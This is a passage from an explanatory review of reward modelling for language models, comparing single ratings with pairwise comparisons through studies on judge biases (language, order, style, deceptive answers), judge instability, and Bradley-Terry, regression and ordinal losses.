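The offset does matter for filtering. With one cut-off for all languages, the share of answers that a reward model accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. In one safety test, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. A developer who checked only pairwise accuracy would have missed this gap, because the model ordered 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly.

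Zhou and colleagues suspect that models score more leniently when they are uncertain what good text looks like. Models did tend to give higher scores to answers whose words they assigned lower probability. But language still predicted the score after the researchers controlled for this, so uncertainty is only part of the explanation.

A separate cut-off for each language would correct the shift but requires software to identify the language. Zhou and colleagues surrounded Hindi content with English and found that one program labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. Applying the wrong cut-off raised acceptance from 50% to 75%. Even Qwen3-32B, a larger model, gave average scores that varied between languages by 1.28 points on safety prompts and by 0.71 on a set of difficult chat prompts.

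### When the order decides the winner

Comparing introduces errors of its own, because one completion has to come first. If g is the first completion's lead in quality and c is the judge's pull towards whatever comes first, a simple model of the verdict is:

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(g + c)$$

Suppose completion A is better than B by 0.5 and c is 1. A wins 82% of the time when it comes first but 38% when it comes second. Randomising the order stops one language model from benefiting systematically, but the order may still make any single verdict wrong.

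The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average. Lin, Zhang and Feng use this formula, where J(A, B) is the probability that the judge picks A when A comes first, and J(B, A) is the probability that it picks B when B comes first:

$$\tilde{J}(A,B) = \frac{J(A,B) + 1 - J(B,A)}{2}$$

In the example, this gives (0.82 + 1 − 0.62)/2 = 0.60, which favours the better completion. If a judge reports only a winner, the developer can record a tie whenever swapping the order of the completions changes the winner. Both methods double the number of runs.

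Large commercial models' judgments can also depend on the order of the answers. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) left GPT models out of one experiment partly because order affected them so strongly. GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of 29 questions in another study, which Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) attributes to A coming first. But Yagubyan also describes randomising the order, and GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, so it may have preferred its own writing.

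### Verdicts that change for irrelevant reasons

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether style can sway a judge told to ignore it. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed three formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs. It then made versions that were more assertive, wordier or more flattering but still followed all three. The judge had to assess only the formatting, so every pair should have been a tie.

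In a second experiment, judges compared answers to ordinary questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels. Another model then rewrote the rejected answer in one of the three styles, and the researchers counted how often the judge's preference changed. Judges could declare a tie in both experiments, and saw each pair in both orders:

| Judge | Ties on equal answers: single scores | Ties on equal answers: comparing | Changed preferences: single scores | Changed preferences: comparing |
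|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

A small bias can decide a comparison between equally good answers without changing their ratings, which explains the tie results. Suppose two answers both deserve a 6 for formatting, and one has an assertive tone that raises the judge's impression of it by 0.2. Both scores still round to 6, but in a comparison the 0.2 decides the winner because it is the only difference between the answers. Letting the judges declare a tie didn't solve the problem, because they hardly ever did. A comparison's sensitivity also lets it detect small differences that matter.

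Single scores may also look more robust than they are. A judge that gives every answer a 6 will never change its preference, but its scores are useless. In the MT-Bench experiment, Tripathi and colleagues measured whether preferences changed, not whether they were right. A rewrite may occasionally have improved an answer, so some of the changes may have been correct.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, did measure accuracy. They used MT-Bench and also LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people:

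| Judge | MT-Bench: single scores | MT-Bench: comparing | Adversarial: single scores | Adversarial: comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparing improved judgments of ordinary answers but worsened them when one answer was deceptive. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the single scores on MT-Bench were whole numbers and many pairs could tie. On the adversarial pairs, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge gives 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4. This makes ties rare, so rounding can't explain why comparing did worse on those pairs.

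Jeong and colleagues asked the judges for written reasons and read 100 that had led to wrong verdicts. In 64, the judge had correctly described the deceptive answer's weakness but still chosen that answer. This resembles Hsee and Zhang's finding that people give too much weight to differences that stand out side by side.

Their remedy, called PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each answer separately, then compare the two with both analyses in view. On the adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-3.5-turbo from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini from 68.0% to 78.1%, about as high as when they scored answers one at a time. GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 37.6% when it analysed each answer with both in view, so reading them separately seems to matter. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR had little effect on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, but lowered GPT-4o-mini by 3.1 points and GPT-4 by 2.6.

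### Unstable winners between near-equal answers

A judge can give different verdicts on different runs even when the order and wording are fixed, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from that judge's most common verdict on the pair. The instability was concentrated in a few pairs. About a third got the same verdict every time, while for eight pairs per judge, more than 20% of verdicts differed from the most common one.

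Scored one at a time, the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. When the gap is that small, random variation can easily decide the winner, and the recorded verdict looks as certain as one between a good answer and a terrible one. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons exaggerate small differences.

But single scores were unstable too. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. If the true gap between two answers is 0.36 points, the average for GPT-4.1-mini, their single scores would be in the wrong order about a third of the time, ignoring rounding. By that estimate, comparing was more stable than scoring answers singly.

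Removing the randomness reduced minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes the judge's verdicts more consistent but no more accurate, and it can hide how close a decision was. Changing only the wording of the prompt reversed or altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

Running the judge several times on the same pair and counting its votes shows how close the decision is. A single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the pairs, reaching 90% took 15 runs. The majority is only the judge's usual verdict, so voting can't correct a consistent preference for assertive answers. A developer could record near-even votes as ties to keep nearly random verdicts out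 of the training data.

These remedies quickly become expensive when a reward model needs to rank many completions. For 16 completions to one prompt, the number of runs would be:

| Method | Judge runs |
|---|---|
| Score each completion once | 16 |
| Compare every pair once | 120 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 240 |
| Analyse each completion first, then compare every pair in both orders | 256 |
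| Compare every pair 11 times | 1,320 |

PREPAIR adds only 16 runs because the judge can reuse each analysis in every comparison. The ring used in *Nemotron 3 Nano* would reduce the 240 runs to 32.

### Whether small models are more exposed

Small models are more prone than large ones to some errors, but not to all. In Tripathi and colleagues' MT-Bench experiment, judges with 3 billion parameters changed their preferences about as often as judges with 70 billion. On the formatting task, the small judges were more easily drawn to assertive and wordy answers, but the large Llama model was more easily drawn to flattery than the small Llama model. Yagubyan tested only two judges, both from OpenAI's cheaper "mini" lines, so that study can't show how stability changes with size.

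Deceptive answers are a greater risk for weak judges. On the adversarial pairs, comparing lowered the score of GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker judge, by 16.3 points and that of GPT-4o by only 1.9. On MT-Bench, comparing raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score by 9.1 points and GPT-4o's by 17.1. OpenAI hasn't published these models' sizes, so the results link the effect of comparing to a judge's ability, which only partly depends on size.

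The evidence from models known to be small is thinner. On adversarial pairs, Prometheus 2, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to judge, fell from 48.9% with single scores to 39.2% when comparing. For Llama-3.1-8B, Jeong and colleagues report two figures for comparing, 48.6% and 61.4%. The lower figure is 12.9 points below the model's result with single scores, while the higher one shows no loss.

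Averaging over score probabilities may give small judges some of the benefit of comparing without these risks. A judge that gives every reply a 1 may still assign a higher probability to a 2 for the better replies, which would raise their averages. Averaging takes one run per completion, but the developer needs access to the model's probabilities. Alali and colleagues recorded only the judges' final scores, so the models that gave every reply a 1 may have distinguished between replies better than their scores suggest.

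## Whether comparisons produce a better reward model

More consistent labels don't guarantee a better reward model. Training pools thousands of labels, so some of the noise in ratings averages out. A badly chosen loss can also waste information in the labels. To find out whether the format matters, a developer would need to collect both ratings and comparisons of the same completions, train the same base model on each, and evaluate the resulting reward models with a test that isn't biased toward either format.

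### Early tests

In an early test, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared the two formats on simulated robots and Atari games. A program that knew each short clip's true reward replaced the human raters. One reward model learned to predict which of two clips had the higher reward, and another learned to predict the rewards themselves, using squared error. Neither format did consistently better on the Atari games, but comparisons worked much better for the robots. The researchers thought this was probably because the robots' rewards varied widely in size, which makes regression harder.

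A program that reports true rewards doesn't have the offset, drift or rounding found in human ratings, so the result doesn't show how well people rate. Ratings from 1 to 5 also avoid the problem of widely varying rewards.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared training a model to prefer better answers with training it to imitate good ones, using language models of many sizes. Preference training did much better on tasks with ranked answers, and its lead often grew with model size, but the two methods did about equally well on tasks where answers were either right or wrong. The ranked and right-or-wrong labels came from different tasks, so the tasks themselves may explain why the results differed.

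### A matched test at 70 billion parameters

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) came much closer to a matched test in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The HelpSteer2 dataset already held ratings of two completions for each of about 10,000 prompts, and they added comparisons of the same completions. Three to five raters judged most pairs. Each rater scored both completions on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Raters could reject both completions as invalid but couldn't declare a tie.

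The raw comparisons had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Another 22% of pairs had an average preference that rounded to zero, and dropping them raised kappa to 0.878. The helpfulness ratings had a kappa of 0.791. Each step removes disagreement by design, and dropping undecided pairs has no equivalent for ratings, so the comparisons' higher kappa doesn't show that people compare more reliably than they rate.

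Comparisons seemed to pick up differences that the ratings missed. Raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. But they had to pick a winner, so many of these preferences could come from guessing. Because the filter keeps the three most similar labels, three matching guesses would look like a consistent preference. If raters guess between the two "slightly better" options, at least three agree 25% of the time with three raters, 62.5% of the time with four, and always with five. A better test of whether these preferences are real is whether they help in training.

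Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse completion. A model's score is its average accuracy over four categories. One of these, Chat-Hard, pits good answers against great ones:

| Training method | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 |
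| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Bradley–Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Regression beat plain Bradley–Terry by 1.5 points, but most of that lead disappeared when the loss took account of how strongly raters preferred the winner. The weighted loss multiplies the ordinary one by the strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better":

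$$L = -m\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\right)$$

If the model scores the two completions 2 and 1 and raters called the first much better, the loss is 3 × 0.31 = 0.94, as if the pair appeared three times in the data. Subtracting a margin of 3 from the score difference instead gives a loss of 2.13, even though the model ranks the two correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a large loss can push a model away from correct predictions. They conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in the labels.

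The gap of 0.3 points between regression and weighted Bradley–Terry is too small to rank them. For each method, the researchers tried three learning rates and several checkpoints, and used RewardBench itself to pick the best one to report. They also retrained the best model in the table after removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench, and its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The training also differed, since regression made two passes over the rated completions and Bradley–Terry made one pass over 6,766 filtered pairs.

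Filtering the labels mattered more than the choice between regression and weighted Bradley–Terry. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs on which raters disagreed widely, the best model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using all the raters' labels instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3.

### What the comparisons added

Training the regression model further on comparisons gave the best result in the table. The gain could have come from the new labels or just from more training with a different loss. To find out which, Wang and colleagues turned the helpfulness ratings into pairs and trained the regression model further on those instead, with the same weighted loss. Its score went from 93.0 to 92.9, whereas training on the real comparisons raised it to 93.7. The comparisons therefore seem to contain information that the ratings lack, although stricter filtering may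 account for part of the gain.

The difference was larger when the researchers used DPO to train a language model directly on each set of pairs. On Arena-Hard, the model trained on real comparisons scored 52.8 and the one trained on converted ratings scored 47.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another test that measures wins against a GPT-4 model, they scored 40.4 and 32.6. But the original model scored 55.7 on Arena-Hard, so both kinds of training lowered its score on that test, and training on real comparisons lowered it less.

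Reversing the order, by training on comparisons first and ratings second, produced a model that scored 92.2, below regression alone. Bradley–Terry training had spread the model's scores from about −35 to 5, while the ratings ran from 0 to 4, so regression began with large errors.

Training on comparisons also removed the absolute meaning of the scores that the regression model had learned. In the strongest version of the combined model, a completion that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one, and the score no longer showed whether a completion was good. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data with a fixed cut-off, and Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning. RewardBench can't detect this loss because it tests only whether a reward model ranks two completions correctly.

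No experiment in *HelpSteer2-Preference* shows which format leads to a better language model after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues got a lower Arena-Hard score with an older regression reward model than with their best reward model (49.3 against 58.6), but the older one was built on Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1, so the format may not be the reason for the difference.

### Ratings with both completions in view

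The raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* saw both completions when they scored them, so every rating the regression model learned from had a reference point. The model's near-tie with weighted Bradley–Terry shows that scoring and choosing can train about equally good reward models when raters see both completions. This may not hold when raters see only one.

The two sets of labels seem to reflect the same judgement. Strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. Both sets also favoured the second completion, by nearly the same small margin. The second had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, while raters preferred the second in 41.6% and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second completions, or raters may have favoured what they read last.

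The comparisons may have benefited from the ratings too, because raters scored each completion separately on five qualities before comparing the two. In the PREPAIR experiments, judge models resisted deceptive answers better when they analysed each answer before comparing them. Raters who compare completions without scoring them first might produce worse comparisons.

### When different people rate and compare

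Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of single completions for *Peering Through Preferences*. Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, wrote five completions for each of about 5,200 prompts. For 500 pairs of these completions, a group of 13 Mechanical Turk workers rated the completions individually from 1 to 7, and a separate group of 13 chose the better one in each pair or called the two equal. Four workers judged each item. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled a much larger set in both formats.

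The researchers turned the ratings into preferences and compared them with the direct choices, combining three people's labels in each format. They report that the formats conflicted in 58% of pairs for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but their tables give these two figures the other way round. Adding up the tables also separates ties from real reversals:

| Ratings against comparisons | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
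|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties therefore account for about three quarters of the conflicts among people. When ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did, both for people (41% against 31%) and for GPT-3.5-Turbo (57% against 47%). GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most completions a 5 or a 6, the kind of bunching we would expect from the argument about rounding.

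Much of the conflict between ratings and comparisons may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often a fourth worker's comparison matched the majority of the other three, counting half a match when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. A new rater using the same format disagreed with the majority about as much as the two formats disagreed with each other. This calculation slightly understates the effect of format, because the ratings and the comparisons each combined three people's labels, which should have produced more agreement than one person against three.

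The same point helps explain why ratings and comparisons matched so closely in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where the same people rated and compared the completions while seeing both. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students also judged in both formats, but at different times. Their level of agreement falls in between, with the two formats giving the same preference in 60% of cases.

Bansal and colleagues also tried scoring two completions side by side. Preferences from these scores conflicted with those from single ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, so the two kinds of rating aren't interchangeable. There was no second round of single ratings to show how much scores vary by chance, so we can't tell how much of the conflict came from seeing the other completion.

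Workers' explanations suggest that the format sometimes changed what they paid attention to. One prompt was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that named two people once each. Neither completion followed the instructions. Two of the three workers who compared them preferred the second, one because it made a riddle while the first was "kind of boring". Workers who rated one completion at a time gave the first about 4 out of 7 and the second about 2, because the second broke nearly every rule. Here the single raters judged each completion against the instructions, and comparing drew workers' attention away from the instructions. This is one example, but it resembles the distinction bias that Hsee and Zhang described.

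### Each format favours its own reward model

Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models, both starting from Alpaca-7B, on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human labels. They trained one on ratings with a squared-error loss and the other on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 completions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected completions against answers from DaVinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model.

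When people compared answers directly, answers picked at random won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When people rated each answer separately, the ratings-trained model improved on random picks by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3. With 553 prompts, that 0.7-point difference could easily be chance, so the comparison-trained model looked clearly better only when people compared answers directly.

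The reversal was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the results and the reward models started from RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model. Bansal and colleagues also trained a third RoBERTa model on ratings converted into pairs, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as the comparison-trained model. These are the win rates against DaVinci-003:

| Labels and loss | Judged by ratings | Judged by comparisons |
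|---|---|---|
| Ratings, squared error | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Ratings converted to pairs, Bradley–Terry | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry | 42.0% | 47.3% |

Each kind of label did best when the evaluation used the same format. The second and third rows use the same loss, so the loss can't explain the reversal between them. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, which probably exaggerates the pattern. A reward model that learns GPT-3.5-Turbo's tendencies in one format will naturally do well when GPT-3.5-Turbo judges in that format.

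The experiment also used more comparisons than ratings. Each prompt had five completions, which need five ratings but ten comparisons, and GPT-3.5-Turbo made each comparison twice, once in each order. The comparisons cost $600 and the ratings $150, so the experiment doesn't show which format is better for a fixed budget. The benefit of comparisons also shrank when the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on the completions that each 7-billion-parameter reward model had picked. The two resulting models were only about one point apart under either form of evaluation.

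These results make benchmarks harder to interpret. A reward model trained on comparisons may score well on a test made of comparisons partly because the test has the same format as its training data. Adding single ratings to the evaluation would help show how much of the model's lead depends on the format.

### Scoring single completions with labels from pairs

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that developers don't need the Bradley–Terry loss to learn from comparisons, since best-of-n sampling only requires the reward model to rank completions correctly. Their alternative splits every pair and labels the winner good and the loser bad, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did for KTO. It then trains a classifier on the individual completions with the logistic loss and uses the classifier's score, before conversion to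 a probability, as the reward.

The method works because better completions win more often. If A beats most other completions, nearly all close copies of A in the data will be labeled "good", so the classifier learns to score similar text highly without being given the completion A was compared with.

Sun and colleagues tested whether comparisons produce a better reward model in more than 12,000 runs. Models with two to eight billion parameters wrote the completions, and the new reward models were small networks trained to score numerical summaries of the text. An existing reward model replaced the raters. It made more mistakes when two completions were close in quality, with overall error rates from 5% to 38%. The researchers then measured how much each new reward model improved on the base model by picking the best of 500 completions.

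The classifier generally did better than Bradley–Terry and lost less accuracy as the labels got noisier. Bradley–Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is surprising, because the simulated mistakes followed the same logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes. When people compare completions, probably more than 10% of their labels are wrong, given how often raters disagree, which would favour the classifier.

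Gorbatovski and colleagues found the opposite when they trained language models directly. Losses based on the difference between completions did better. Sun's small networks took fixed summaries of the text as input and learned from simulated labels. Neither result settles which loss is best for a full-sized reward model trained on human judgements.

The classifier takes in one completion at a time, but its labels come from comparisons. A completion is labeled good if it won its comparison and bad if it lost, even when both answers were excellent or both were dangerous. A probability above one half therefore means that a completion would probably beat a typical alternative, so a developer couldn't use it to decide whether the completion is good enough.

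Sun and colleagues also tried comparing completions to different prompts, such as an explanation of why the sky is blue and a recipe for soup. These comparisons trained better reward models than comparisons between completions to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when the completions to each prompt were similar, because the reward model learned little from comparisons between near-equal completions. In theory, comparing across prompts could also reduce the problem of arbitrary levels, since it links the scores for different prompts. A single arbitrary constant would then remain for the whole dataset instead of one for each prompt.

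It is less clear whether people could make such comparisons. The simulated rater already had a score for every completion and only compared the scores. A person would have to decide whether a good explanation of the sky is better than a good recipe, which seems at least as hard as rating each one.

### Graded preferences and ties

Plain Bradley–Terry training treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same label and has no place for a tie. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend the loss to cover these answers. Let z be 1 if the first completion is better, 0 if the second is better, and something in between for a weaker preference:

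$$L = -z\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

A tie sets z to 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. If "slightly better" sets z to 0.8, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1.39. A graded label therefore sets a target difference between the scores, which keeps training from pushing them far apart when the two completions are nearly equal in quality.

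The method assumes that labels match, on average, the share of people who would prefer the first completion. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. This makes the label precise, but raters then judge how many people would prefer a completion instead of how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum's medical example showed that the share of people who prefer a completion is a poor guide to importance.

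To test the benefit, Liu and colleagues trained two small reward models on labels simulated by a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They kept the pairs the same and varied only how much of the simulated preference the labels recorded. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs:

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
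| Winner or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. Moving from three levels to five improved the Llama model by 0.8 points and barely improved the Gemma model. On new pairs from the training dataset, the four kinds of label gave nearly the same accuracy, so the extra detail helped mainly on unfamiliar data.

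Human labels may help less than the simulated ones did. The simulated labels satisfied the method's assumption exactly, and each one contained some of the information a much larger reward model had learned. A person who clicks "slightly better" may be expressing uncertainty, a mild preference or a guess about what other people would prefer, and different raters may use the button differently.

A second experiment varied the share of ties while holding the number of training pairs at 32,768. Replacing a quarter to three quarters of the decisive labels with ties raised both models' accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset. RewardBench results ranged from 75.5% to 77.5% for Llama and from 82.4% to 84.9% for Gemma, with no clear pattern. Training on ties alone left both models at or below chance. The experiment shows that some ties are usable as training data, but not how many a developer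 should include.

According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected preferences at four levels of strength for Llama 3, merged the top two levels for training and discarded the rest. The 22% of pairs that *HelpSteer2-Preference* left out as undecided could also be used in training as ties, though that study didn't test whether this would help.

### What small reward models can learn

The experiments with small reward models do not test the central claim about them, because none isolates the effect of format on a model trained on people's judgements. Bansal and colleagues come closest. They trained RoBERTa models on single ratings and on comparisons with the same loss, but a language model supplied all the training labels, and which format did better depended on how the same language model judged the results. The experiments on classification and graded preferences varied the loss or the detail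 of the labels, and none of their reward models learned from single ratings.

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, provide better evidence that a very small model can learn from comparisons. They used OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, to supply preference labels. They divided about 100,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data into two parts and trained the small model on the first part with DPO. For the second part, they hid the human labels and had the model score each completion separately, by how much more likely training had made it to write that completion. They then labeled the higher-scoring completion in each pair the winner.

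Larger models then trained with DPO on either the small model's labels or the original human ones. A separate reward model scored the results:

| Model trained on the labels | Labels from the 125-million model | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 6.91 | 6.69 |

The small model's labels did slightly better in every row. Individual human labels are noisy, and a model trained on many of them can average out some of the mistakes, so it could do better without understanding the conversations better than people did. Tao and Li found that when the small model disagreed with the human label, its choice was the higher-quality completion in nearly half of cases. When GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers on 100 prompts, neither source of labels had a clear advantage.

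A larger labeller made little difference. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, labels from a trained eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave a score of 4.91, and labels from OPT-125M gave 4.84. Labels from GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on these comparisons, gave 4.52. Training on the task seems to have mattered more than size here, as it did for the small judge that Zangooei and colleagues trained.

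OPT-125M scored each completion separately, yet its labels were good enough to train models a hundred times its size. A small model that has learned from many comparisons can therefore score a completion without a second one to compare it with. Tao and Li didn't train a labeller on single ratings, so we don't know whether a model of the same size would have learned just as much from those.
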